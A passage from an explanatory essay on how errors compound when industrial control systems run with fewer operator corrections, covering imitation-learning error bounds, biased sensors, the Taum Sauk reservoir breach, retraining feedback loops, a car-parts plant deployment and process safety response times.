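For a = 1.2, the correction probability p must exceed about 0.31 to satisfy this condition, but only about 0.17 to keep the average finite. A plant with p = 0.2 meets only the second requirement. Its deviation is below 4d more than half the time, but a run of 40 decisions without a correction takes it past 7,300d. If the plant makes a decision every ten minutes, such a run would occur about once in nine months, so a three-month trial would probably not include one.

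In a real plant the variance would not be infinite. Valves stop when they are fully open, and people notice large deviations more easily than small ones, so p should rise as the deviation grows (unless a faulty sensor conceals it). The infinite result still suggests that a few long runs account for most of the risk. An engineer who must keep the deviation within a fixed limit may find the chance of crossing that limit more useful than the average or the variance. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, also use the probability of staying within a limit for a related problem, the loss of sensor readings on a network.

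Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) had already found the a² threshold in that problem, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as a vehicle's position, by predicting its next value from a model and adjusting the prediction when a measurement arrives. In their set-up, each measurement travels over an unreliable network and arrives with probability λ. Without a measurement the filter can only predict, and if the system is unstable, the variance of the filter's error grows at each step until a measurement arrives.

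"Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations" proves that an unstable system has a critical value for λ, the probability that a measurement arrives. Above this value, the expected variance of the estimation error stays bounded. At or below it, the variance grows without limit from at least some starting conditions. The critical value is at least 1 − 1/α², where α is the growth factor of the system's fastest-growing component, and equals 1 − 1/α² in a system with one variable. For a one-variable system with a growth factor of 1.25, the critical value is 0.36. In a simulation of this case, the error grew dramatically at λ = 0.3, but the filter kept working at λ = 0.4.

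With p in place of λ and a in place of α, this is the condition for a finite variance in the plant. But the theorem is about estimation, as Sinopoli and colleagues point out. A lost reading makes a controller less certain about the plant, while a missed correction leaves the plant in the wrong state. The mathematics is the same because in both cases an error grows between readings or corrections that arrive at random. The theorem does not show how often operators intervene.

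Both calculations also assume that every decision has the same chance of being corrected, independently of the others. In practice, missed corrections are more likely to cluster. Suppose a plant with a = 1.1 makes hourly decisions, and operators correct it with probability 0.4 during the day and never during a 12-hour night. The overall p is still 0.2, but by morning the deviation is at least 21d, three times the average in the table. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations: Tail Distribution and Critical Value* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) extends the estimation problem to clustered losses, where the network alternates between good and bad periods.

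### Mistakes that lead into unfamiliar territory

So far d has been the same whatever the plant's operating conditions. A model trained on data may also make larger or more frequent errors once the plant leaves the conditions covered by that data. Researchers have studied this mainly in imitation learning, which trains software to copy an expert from records of the expert's actions. A model trained on operators' past settings would be an industrial example.

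Suppose software trained to copy an expert chooses wrongly in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the software can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than Tε. This is because one mistake may lead to a situation the expert never met, where the software has nothing to copy and may go wrong at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

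The cost of the stockpile follows the same pattern if the company pays hourly for each surplus load. Over 100 hours the total is 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 load-hours. Over 200 hours it is 20,100, so twice the time costs about four times as much.

A follow-up paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), introduced a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The software first learns from the expert's runs. It then takes control, and the expert labels the situations it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. The software retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. The bound on the extra loss becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the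 loss grows in proportion to T. But if a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" describes tests on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Software that learned only from a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. Software trained with DAgger, which adds the driver's corrections for situations the software itself gets into, stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so software trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck right in front of one.

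Records from a well-run plant probably have the same gap. In advisory mode, operators keep the column away from states the model would have reached on its own, so even years of logs may contain few examples of those states or of how to get out of them. A company could gather such examples by letting the model control a simulator, or the plant itself under close supervision, and recording how operators correct its errors.

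Even without such corrections, the gap between the software's performance and the expert's can grow only in proportion to T, rather than quadratically. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for cases where the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the software can represent the expert's rule and uses one rule throughout, and training uses the logarithmic loss, a standard score based on the probability that the software gave to the expert's actual choice. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitation relatively worse.

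### Exponential growth in a stable plant

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such guarantees depend on the software matching the expert exactly. Software can do that when it chooses between buttons or words. With a continuous setting, it can get very close, such as 10.19 tonnes of steam an hour instead of 10.2, but it will practically never match exactly, and the small differences may compound.

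Their main theorem concerns systems that are stable in a strong sense, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it. Even here, they proved, there are problems for which the imitator's error in operation is at least a constant times

min{1.05ᵀ ε, cap}

where ε is the scale of the error on the expert's own data and the cap depends on how sharply the software's actions may vary with the state. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

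Errors can grow even in a plant that would settle by itself, because the growth factor a depends on both the plant and the software. For example, a column might keep 80 per cent of a deviation from one decision to the next, while the model's response removes another 50 percentage points, so that a = 0.3. If the column passes the point where more steam makes the separation worse, the same response adds 50 percentage points instead, and a becomes 1.3. The deviation then grows with each decision, although the column would have recovered if the model had not changed the steam.

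The proof uses two systems of this sort. Each is stable alone and stable with its own expert, but each expert's policy destabilises the other system. The experts' records look the same for both, because the experts never stray in the direction where the systems differ. Whatever the software learns from those records, it will either imitate badly or destabilise one of the two. Simchowitz and colleagues also give a simpler, one-variable illustration, in which the next state is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, with ρ above 1 and the sign unknown. If the software responds with u = kx, the deviation grows by a factor of |ρ + k| in one case and |ρ − k| in the other, and no value of k brings both below 1. (This simpler system is unstable without control, unlike the pair in the proof.)

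The theorem applies when the software is not given a model of how the system behaves, learns only from the expert's records and cannot experiment. Its policy must also be smooth and memoryless, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. But if the system is unstable without control, the error can double at every step (again up to a cap) whatever kind of policy the software uses.

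These worst-case results prove that such systems exist, but the walking robot of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, shows that errors need not grow this way in practice. An experiment that Simchowitz and colleagues ran on their own difficult system may be the most useful warning for a plant. As training went on, the software's score on held-out expert data improved while its performance in operation got worse. A good fit to historical data is therefore weak evidence that a model is ready to run without an operator.

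### Ways to stop the growth

Each condition of the theorem suggests a remedy. If engineers know how the plant behaves, they can restrict the software to policies that keep it stable. They can also collect more varied data, since Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors in ordinary imitation don't grow exponentially when the expert's records cover a wide enough range of states.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two other practices limit the growth of errors. One is action chunking, in which the software plans a series of actions and carries out several before it checks the system's state again. This gives a stable system time to settle before the software can react badly to its earlier error. If the series is long enough, the total error stays within a constant multiple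 of the training error, however long the task. The minimum length is proportional to 1/log(1/ρ), where ρ is the share of a deviation that survives each step. Other things being equal, a system that keeps 95 per cent of a deviation at each step needs a series more than four times as long as one that keeps 80 per cent.

Chunking only works if the system settles by itself. Zhang and colleagues observe that fast low-level controllers often provide this stability in robots. Regulatory control should stabilize a plant in much the same way, which is a reason to have a model send setpoints to well-tuned loops instead of moving the valves directly.

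The other method, for systems that do not settle by themselves, is to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions while recording the action the expert intended. The records then show how the expert recovers, so repeated rounds of correction are not needed. The expert must be able to stabilise the system, and some runs must be free of disturbances. Doing this on a live furnace would waste product and might be dangerous, so it is more likely to be done in a simulator.

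Researchers still dispute how much compounding matters in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that chunking helps robots mainly because human experts remember what they have just done, while many robots receive only the last one or two camera frames. In a simulated furniture-assembly task with a memoryless expert, compounding error had a large effect when the robot learned from 100 demonstrations, but a much smaller one with 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues may have found a larger effect because they trained on relatively little data.

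Three rounds of expert corrections fixed basic failures such as missed insertions, but when the original expert had relied on memory, the robot still lined up a table leg again and again without inserting it. An operator's correction may be just as hard to learn from if the operator made it because of a phone call from the boiler house. Giving the robot a longer history of observations helped more, and a plant model might likewise gain more from a record of recent maintenance than from another year of corrections.

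### Measured growth factors

The theorems treat the rate of growth as fixed, but direct measurements suggest that it varies a lot. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected a small error into one action at many points in twelve simulated robot tasks and compared the result with an undisturbed run. When the robot carried out the rest of its recorded actions without correcting for the error, the deviation grew fast enough to at least double over 24 steps in 3 to 31 per cent of the states from the demonstrations, depending on the task. It shrank at a comparable rate in at most 5.5 per cent of states, and in most states it did neither.

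Over the first 8 steps alone, growth fast enough to double the deviation was much more common, occurring in 40 to 85 per cent of states. The deviation typically rose quickly and then levelled off. An engineer who estimated a from the first few decisions after a disturbance and then applied the formula to 50 decisions could therefore overestimate the final deviation enormously.

Goyal repeated the test with software that reacted to the new state at every step. This often stopped the deviation from growing rapidly but seldom made it clearly shrink, so feedback from a learned model does not guarantee recovery. The tests used robot arms learning from demonstrations, so the percentages don't apply to refineries, but engineers could use the same method there. With a good simulator, they could introduce a small setpoint error from many starting points and measure whether it grows.

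### When removing the operator causes no growth

Removing the operator lowers p but doesn't change a, the growth factor of the plant and the model, so it cannot by itself make errors compound in a process that settles on its own. If the error starts at zero, a stays constant and below 1, and each new error is no larger than d, the deviation never exceeds d/(1 − a), however long the plant runs unattended.

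The limit isn't always low enough to keep the product within its specification. For a = 0.8 it is 5d, which may already be too high. For a = 0.99 it is 100d, and the error approaches that limit so slowly that the process behaves much like a stockpile for the first few dozen decisions.

Automatic feedback can also replace the operator's corrections by lowering the growth factor, *a*. If the dispatch model measures the stockpile accurately every hour and cuts the next delivery by 30 per cent of any excess, *a* falls from 1 to 0.7 and the excess levels off at about 3.3 truckloads without an operator. That is less than the average excess of 4 truckloads when the model did not use stockpile measurements and an operator corrected the pile at one decision in five.

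## Errors the automatic system cannot see

Feedback keeps the stockpile at its target only if the dispatch model receives an accurate measurement of the pile. If the level gauge reads 10 truckloads too low, the model will hold the pile about 10 loads too high while every screen shows it on target. Someone who looks at the pile may notice, but the model won't correct the error because it compares the target only with the gauge reading.

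### A biased sensor

Suppose the true value is y and the sensor adds a bias b, so that the reading is y + b. A good controller with a target of r moves the plant until y + b = r, which means that it holds the true value at

y = r − b

When a sensor is wrong, a more precise controller reproduces its error more exactly in the plant. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes this in an electrolyzer, which uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. If the current sensor is faulty, the controller brings the measured current to the setpoint but leaves the true current off it.

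Feedback also removes some of the evidence. When a sensor drifts, the controller keeps its reading flat, so the change shows up in whatever the controller adjusts, such as a valve position or a heating time, instead of in the sensor's trend. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tests fault detection on a model helicopter, notes that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault and so makes it harder to detect. Software that also monitors the valves has a better chance of finding a biased sensor, although a change in feed or weather can move a valve just as far.

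### A slow drift in a drying kiln

Boone and Simpson's chapter *Inspection and Maintenance of Dry Kilns and Equipment*, in the USDA Forest Service's *Dry Kiln Operator's Manual* (1991), describes how small faults cause the controls to make wrong adjustments in a timber kiln, a heated chamber that dries sawn boards. Kilns measure humidity with a "wet-bulb" thermometer, whose wet cloth wick cools it by evaporation, lowering its reading. If the wick dries out, the reading rises as if the air were more humid, and the controller opens the vents unnecessarily. If water drips on the ordinary thermometer, its reading falls and the controller overheats the kiln.

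Suppose a controller dries each load of boards until a moisture sensor reads 10 per cent, measured as the weight of water relative to the weight of dry wood. Each load takes a week. The sensor is accurate at first but drifts upwards by 0.1 percentage points a day. The first load finishes at a true 9.3 per cent, the second at 8.6 and the third at 7.9. The tenth load finishes at 3 per cent, while the sensor still reads 10.

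On day 21, when the third load is ready, the available evidence would look like this:

| Evidence | How often it arrives | What it shows on day 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture sensor | Every minute | 10%, as intended |
| Drying time and fuel use | Once a load | Higher than usual, but thick boards or cold weather could explain it |
| Oven test of sample boards | Once a load, about a day late | About 8%, give or take 1 point |
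| Weight of the load before and after drying | Once a load | About 8%, give or take 1.4 points |
| Walk round the kiln | Once a shift | Perhaps a loose sensor pin or cracked boards, but no moisture figure |

In the oven test, someone weighs a piece of board, dries it completely and weighs it again. A piece that goes from 540 to 500 grams contained 40 grams of water, or 8 per cent of its dry weight. The uncertainty of 1 percentage point allows for differences between boards.

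The weights before and after drying give a mass balance. A load that arrives at 64 tonnes and 60 per cent moisture contains 40 tonnes of dry wood, so it should weigh 44 tonnes at 10 per cent. On day 21 it weighs about 43.2 tonnes. But if the boards arrived at 62 per cent, the load contains only 39.5 tonnes of dry wood, which raises the calculated final moisture by nearly 1.4 points.

By then the sensor has sent more than 30,000 readings, and the oven has produced two results, with a third due the next day. The first result is too close to 10 per cent to prove anything. A supervisor who waits for two clear results will have overdried three loads and put a fourth in the kiln. AI agents also missed a drifting sensor in a kiln trial by the research institute RISE.

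Other checks are meant to find the cause of an error. Boone and Simpson recommend changing the wick with every load, or more often if necessary, and checking the instruments frequently against separate thermometers. They also point out that if the wet-bulb reading is higher than the ordinary temperature, the instrument is out of calibration. Software could apply that rule every minute, but the rule would miss most small errors. The University of Kentucky advises owners of kilns with moisture sensors to check that every pin is connected and working. It also advises labeling sample boards so that people know which one the controller is reading.

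Laboratory evidence can be wrong too. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) reports that results in process plants may arrive hours or days after sampling, and that operators commonly flip a switch to accept or reject each one. The control system uses accepted results to correct its soft sensors, which are models that estimate product quality from other measurements. A company that removes its operators has to give someone else the job of accepting or rejecting results. Otherwise bad results may enter the control loop automatically, or good ones may never reach it.

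### The overfilled reservoir at Taum Sauk

On 14 December 2005 the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri overflowed. The plant stored energy by pumping water up to the reservoir and later letting it run back through turbines. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) reports that the display showed a water level of 1,593.7 feet when the last pump stopped. The true level was about 1,597.7 feet, and the lowest part of the wall was at 1,597.0. The overflow broke the embankment, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

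The owner, AmerenUE, had installed a new liner the year before and had not bolted down the pipe that held the level sensors, because the bolts would have pierced the liner. The pipe later moved, and the sensors read low. The software averaged their readings, but averaging can't remove an error that the sensors share.

Staff had found part of the problem. In September they compared the display with the water at the wall and raised the readings by 0.4 feet. In October they noticed that the pipe had moved and lowered the pumps' cut-off level by 2 feet. By 13 December the error had grown to about 4.2 feet. On the morning before the breach, a pressure gauge in the power station read that much higher than the display. AmerenUE didn't use this gauge to control pumping because it was less precise and moving water disturbed its readings, but it was precise enough to reveal a four-foot error when the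 water was still.

On the day of the breach, the automatic system stopped the first pump and an operator at a distant control centre stopped the second by hand. The operator had instructions to stop it just short of the automatic limit, and relied on the same wrong display. Human approval gave no protection because the operator had no independent information. Nobody was at the site to check for overfilling, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. The plant's superintendent told investigators that he had felt pressure after lowering the water level, because it reduced power output. The backup probes meant to stop the pumps hung higher than the lowest part of the wall.

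Many sensor errors do much less harm. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated ventilation in 20 building zones over 30 days, comparing a controller that used drifting carbon dioxide sensors with an ideal one that used the true values. The two disagreed on 2.59 per cent of decisions under normal drift and 7 per cent when the drift was eight times as strong, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly differed. Smoothing the readings increased disagreement under normal drift to 6.31 per cent and brought no meaningful benefit.

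The conditions in that simulation reduced the harm that drift could do, though. The drift was random, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel, and the controller had limited influence over the air. With no control at all, the share of time above the carbon dioxide threshold rose only from 41 to 48 per cent. At Taum Sauk, the error went in one direction, and the reservoir had no spillway to carry away surplus water.

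### Checks that repeat the mistake

A simulator can test each recommendation before it reaches the plant. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design in which one AI agent proposes actions to deal with a fault and another runs them in a plant simulator. If the simulated plant breaks a limit or fails to recover, the agents get a report and can try again. If they find no safe plan in time, the safety system takes over.

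Testing the optimiser's proposals in a simulator catches those that fail under the simulator's own description of the plant, but not errors in that description. If the optimiser's model of a distillation column omits the point where more steam makes separation worse, and the simulator uses the same equations, every proposed increase in steam will pass, however many scenarios are run.

A checker that shares even some of the system's faulty assumptions can miss far more errors than an independent one. Suppose 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong and an independent checker misses 5 per cent of those. Then 5 recommendations in 10,000 will be both wrong and approved. But if half the errors come from an assumption that the checker shares, it will approve all of those, and the number will rise to between 52 and 53.

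The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope was made to the wrong shape because the instrument used to test it was faulty. Its maker, Perkin-Elmer, tested the mirror repeatedly during shaping with an optical instrument called a reflective null corrector, in which one lens was about 1.3 millimetres out of place. The same instrument provided the only acceptance test of the mirror's shape, and Rodney writes in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* that the final data appeared "perfect". The error became known only when the telescope sent back poor images from orbit.

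Tests with two other instruments had shown anomalies, but Perkin-Elmer did not formally report them. Independent consultants later concluded that cross-checking would have revealed discrepancies too large to ignore. They also judged the faulty instrument the logical choice if the company was going to use only one. A second instrument, like the pressure gauge at Taum Sauk, can be a useful check without being better than the first, as long as it can go wrong in a different way.

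### Retraining on the system's own decisions

Companies retrain plant models because equipment wears and raw materials change. In advisory mode, the new data include recommended settings that operators refused, halved or delayed. In closed-loop mode, the data mostly record what the model chose, so the settings vary less and no longer include operators' corrections, which would show where the model was wrong.

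*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of feedback loop. In a direct loop, a model influences the data that will later train it. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world, so neither system's own records show the connection. For example, a kiln model might learn to dry more slowly whenever steam pressure is low, while a boiler model learns to make less steam because the kiln is using less. Each model would fit its own data well. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that earlier decisions can shape the validation data as well as the training data, and that the effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

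Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ* = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ*)} ℓ(z; θ)

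Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits a data point z. Retraining a stable model leaves it unchanged.

A hypothetical furnace needs 100 units of fuel an hour. A model trained on poor records forecasts 120, and the control system supplies whatever the model forecasts. If a separate loop trims half the excess, the log records 110. Retraining on that log gives a forecast of 110, the next log records 105, and the forecast approaches 100. Without the trimming loop, the log records 120 and retraining gives 120 again. Measured against the log, the model has no forecasting error, but the furnace wastes 20 units an hour. If the control system also adds a 5 per cent safety margin, the forecast rises to 126, then 132.3, and after ten retrainings it is about 195. An operator who occasionally turned the fuel down would have left some evidence in the log that the furnace could run on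 less.

The multiplier between retrainings works like the growth factor between decisions. It is 0.5 with trimming, 1 without it and 1.05 with the margin. The general theory uses a similar quantity, ρ, which is larger when the data respond more strongly to the model. As *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if ρ is below 1 and certain other assumptions hold. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining can diverge. Convergence does not guarantee a good result, since the furnace model that wastes 20 units an hour is also stable.

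### Why closed-loop data can fail to identify the process

Let y be a temperature's deviation from its target and u the change in heating. Suppose that, apart from random disturbances,

next y = g·y + h·u

where g is the share of a deviation that remains by itself and h is the effect of heating. The true values are g = 0.9 and h = 0.5. The controller always applies u = −0.8y, so

next y = (0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8)y = 0.5y

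In the logs, each deviation halves by the next decision. But g = 0.6 and h = 0.125 would produce the same logs, because 0.6 − 0.125 × 0.8 is also 0.5. So would g = 0.1 and h = −0.5, which would mean that heating cools the plant. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these values, because u is always the same multiple of y.

Suppose retraining produces a faulty model with coefficients 0.6 and 0.125 that fits the old logs perfectly. Under this model, the controller should apply u = −4.8y to remove a deviation in one step. In the real plant, the next deviation is then (0.9 − 0.5 × 4.8)y = −1.5y. The temperature swings from one side of the target to the other, and after five decisions the deviation is 7.6 times its original size.

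An operator who sometimes halved the heating change would have solved the problem. With u = −0.4y, the deviation shrinks to 0.7 of its size, and only g = 0.9 and h = 0.5 fit both results. This works only if the log records the change the operator actually made, and if the operator didn't halve it because of something unrecorded that also affects the temperature.

*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a similar system, whose parameters engineers can determine without feedback but may not be able to with it. Engineers can address this by learning more about the controller or by adding variation from outside. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a paper on electric power systems, states the usual requirement that inputs be "persistently exciting", meaning that they keep varying in enough different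 ways.

Closed-loop data can even make a cause appear to have the opposite effect. Siang and colleagues describe a distillation column whose controller adjusts the reflux, the condensed liquid that returns to the top of the column. More reflux makes the top product purer. But the controller and the operators add reflux when purity is low, so the logs show high reflux alongside low purity. A model that learned only this correlation would recommend less reflux just when the column needed more. Operators' corrections don't necessarily make the data informative, because an operator who always reacts the same way adds another feedback loop.

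*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes a sugar mill in Queensland in the 1990s. One controller changed the speed of the rollers to control the height of cane in a chute, and another moved a flap to control the rollers' torque. To collect useful data for designing a faster controller, engineers had to deliberately vary the speed by as much as 30 per cent of its full range and the flap by as much as 20 per cent of its range. The first new controller still performed poorly, because the slow controllers running during the experiment had left the data with too little information about fast changes. A second experiment, with a faster controller running, produced a model good enough for the final design.

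According to the models, the flap also had almost no direct effect on torque, contrary to what the engineers had long believed. To test this, they switched off the feedback and moved the flap. Over about eight minutes, the torque barely changed while the chute steadily filled. The old arrangement had worked indirectly. When the chute filled, the rollers sped up and torque fell. The second controller then opened the flap to restore the torque, which let the cane out. Years of adequate performance had seemed to support the engineers' mistaken explanation.

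### Liveline's models in car-parts plants

Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, has run a system that retrains itself in several car-parts plants since 2023. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), all Liveline employees, report in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* that the system manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. In each pair, a "physics" model learns from plant data to predict outputs such as melt temperature and part dimensions. Reinforcement learning then trains a control policy to adjust the setpoints, using the physics model as a simulator.

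Software reviews every pair once a week and starts retraining if performance has fallen, the equipment has changed or enough new data has accumulated. Retraining happens about 3.2 times per product per quarter. Several versions are compared on past production runs, and the best must beat the current model and meet fixed thresholds before it goes into use. About 78 per cent of retrained models pass. If none passes, a PID controller runs the line. At other times the controller runs in parallel and takes over if the learned policy is unavailable or produces an out-of-range setpoint, or if an operator overrides it.

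The company reports no safety incidents attributable to the learned models and a 28 to 45 per cent improvement in C_pk, a measure of process stability, over uncontrolled operation. C_pk is the distance from the average output to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. The uncontrolled baseline is a simulation in the physics model, which predicted the direction of change correctly 78 per cent of the time on average. The gain over the tuned PID controller was 10 to 25 per cent. The average C_pk was already 2.63 without control, which puts the nearest limit almost eight standard deviations away. A higher average therefore does not necessarily mean many fewer defects, although some individual outputs may have been closer to their limits.

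These safeguards still leave some errors undetected. A PID controller that reads the same biased sensor will hold the same wrong value. The physics model is checked against real production data before use, but the policy is trained inside that model, and part of the policy's score depends on the model's predictions. Liveline also rejects 8 to 12 per cent of data packages, partly by comparing the spread of the outputs with the specification range. This may exclude data from runs that were too steady to be informative, but variation in the outputs doesn't guarantee that the settings varied independently of them.

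The most unusual safeguard is a penalty for departing from established practice. The system scores each policy as

S = 0.3R + 0.2C_pk − 0.5|Δ|

where R is the reward for staying near targets and within limits, C_pk is averaged over the outputs, and Δ is the average difference between the policy's suggested setpoints and those in the records. Liveline chose the weights at one plant, using data on which policies operators had accepted.

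When Liveline removed the penalty at one plant for six months, operators overrode a reported 23 per cent of policies, although all the policies had met the accuracy and stability thresholds. The paper gives the sample as 15 policies, which can't yield 23 per cent, since three overrides would be 20 per cent and four about 27. With so few policies, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 50 per cent. The paper gives no override rate with the penalty in place, so the size of the penalty's effect is unknown. The figures come from the company's internal dashboards, and no outside auditor has checked them.

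The overrides also do not show whether the operators were right. They may have recognised a danger that was missing from the data, or they may have rejected a better method because it was unfamiliar. The penalty preserves both their knowledge and their habits. It also keeps the policy near settings for which the physics model has data. This may be its greatest benefit, because a learned model is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

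The penalty may make the system discard an improvement because it is too different. Raising C_pk from the PID controller's 3.05 to the best reported value, 3.81, adds only about 0.15 to the score. If the reward stays the same, an average setpoint difference of about 0.3, in the score's units, cancels that gain. Some unusual policies can still escape the penalty because Δ averages positive and negative differences. For example, a policy that sets a temperature 5 degrees too high half the time and 5 degrees too low the other half has an average difference of zero.

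Over time, the penalty may also stop keeping policies close to the operators' practice. The paper doesn't specify whether the recorded setpoints come only from periods when operators chose them. If they include the learned policy's own choices, each new policy has to resemble its predecessor rather than the operators. At Liveline's rates of retraining and approval, a product gets about ten new policies a year. If each one raised a temperature by 1 degree, the line would be 10 degrees from the operators' practice after a year, even though each comparison had found a gap of only 1 degree. Comparing every policy with a fixed period of operator control would prevent this, but that record would go out of date as materials and equipment changed.

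## Speed, delay and the operator who is left to supervise

When a control policy changes ten times a year, staff have weeks to notice each step away from their usual practice. A controller that acts once a minute can take ten such steps in ten minutes. The harm then depends heavily on how often the controller acts and how soon someone or something stops it.

### Exposure

The detection delay is the time between the first wrong action and the moment at which someone or something stops it. Exposure is the number of actions that the affected units take during that delay. If each unit takes r actions a minute, the delay is D minutes and the fault affects N units, then

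exposure = r × D × N

If each of 40 units takes one action a minute and the delay is 30 minutes, the exposure is 1 × 30 × 40 = 1,200 actions. This assumes that all 40 units go wrong together, as they might if they ran the same faulty model. If only one unit went wrong, the exposure would be 30 actions.

Requiring human approval reduces exposure to errors partly because it is slow. Forty units that each produce a recommendation every minute produce 2,400 an hour. If an operator spent half a minute on each, the plant would need 20 operators to keep up. A company that wants decisions at that rate can't have people check them all.

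The harm from 1,200 actions depends on whether they repeat the same error or add to it. Suppose each unit is a distillation column that needs 10 tonnes of steam an hour, and the model sets 10.2. Writing 10.2 every minute has no more effect than writing it once. The waste is proportional to the delay, so after half an hour each column has used 0.1 tonnes too much, a total of 4 tonnes for all 40.

If the model instead adds another 0.2 tonnes an hour at every action, each column is receiving 16 tonnes an hour after 30 actions, and the 40 columns have together wasted 62 tonnes. Halving the delay to 15 minutes would cut the waste to 16 tonnes. Keeping the 30-minute delay but acting only every ten minutes would cut it to 8 tonnes.

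Exposure is a poor guide to the risk of actions that are immediately dangerous. If the software opens the wrong valve on a reactor, the next 29 actions may add little to the harm.

### How much time the plant allows

Engineers already have a measure of how fast a plant can become dangerous. Process safety time, in the definition that EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* takes from the international standard IEC 61508, is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. (EEMUA is an association of companies that use industrial equipment.) Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the part of this period that remains after an alarm:

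time available = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) / rate of change

In one example, a compressor has an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 10 degrees a minute, the operator would have 4 minutes between the alarm and the limit. Real rates of change vary, so each estimate is checked in a simulation of the plant.

The operator has to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it in the time available. Akintoye and Harrow cite EEMUA's alarm guide, which recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for the response to a safety alarm. They simulated three faults around a column in a chemical plant: the compressor overheating, pressure rising in the column and liquid running out at its base. All three left the operator well under 20 minutes, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safety layer for any of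 them.

Bridges (2017) accepts shorter times in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*. Operators should have more than 5 minutes if they can complete the response in the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. The response should also fit within half the process safety time, which must therefore exceed 10 minutes in the first case and 20 in the second. Some faults allow much longer. In one example, operators have over an hour to switch storage tanks when the level runs low.

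The shorter minimums assume that operators have a written troubleshooting guide and practise regularly, perhaps with one drill per operator per alarm per year. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), from the consultancy exida, also assumes proper training but gives an operator a 90 per cent chance of responding correctly only with more time (over 20 minutes), clear indications and constant monitoring. An optimiser may set a wrong setpoint without triggering an alarm, and operators may have no rehearsed response, so even 20 minutes could be too little.

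HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives the general principle that companies should set alarm levels so that operators can finish their response before the plant's condition escalates. But White's *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* reports that the required action went wrong or came too late in a disproportionate share of process safety incidents.

Automatic protection is much faster. According to the refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), many sensors respond within seconds, and shut-off valves take roughly half a second to 2 seconds per inch of their size. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time. According to the consultancy Kenexis, engineers have used the term "process safety time" so inconsistently that the committee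 responsible for IEC 61511 is replacing it with "maximum equipment response time".

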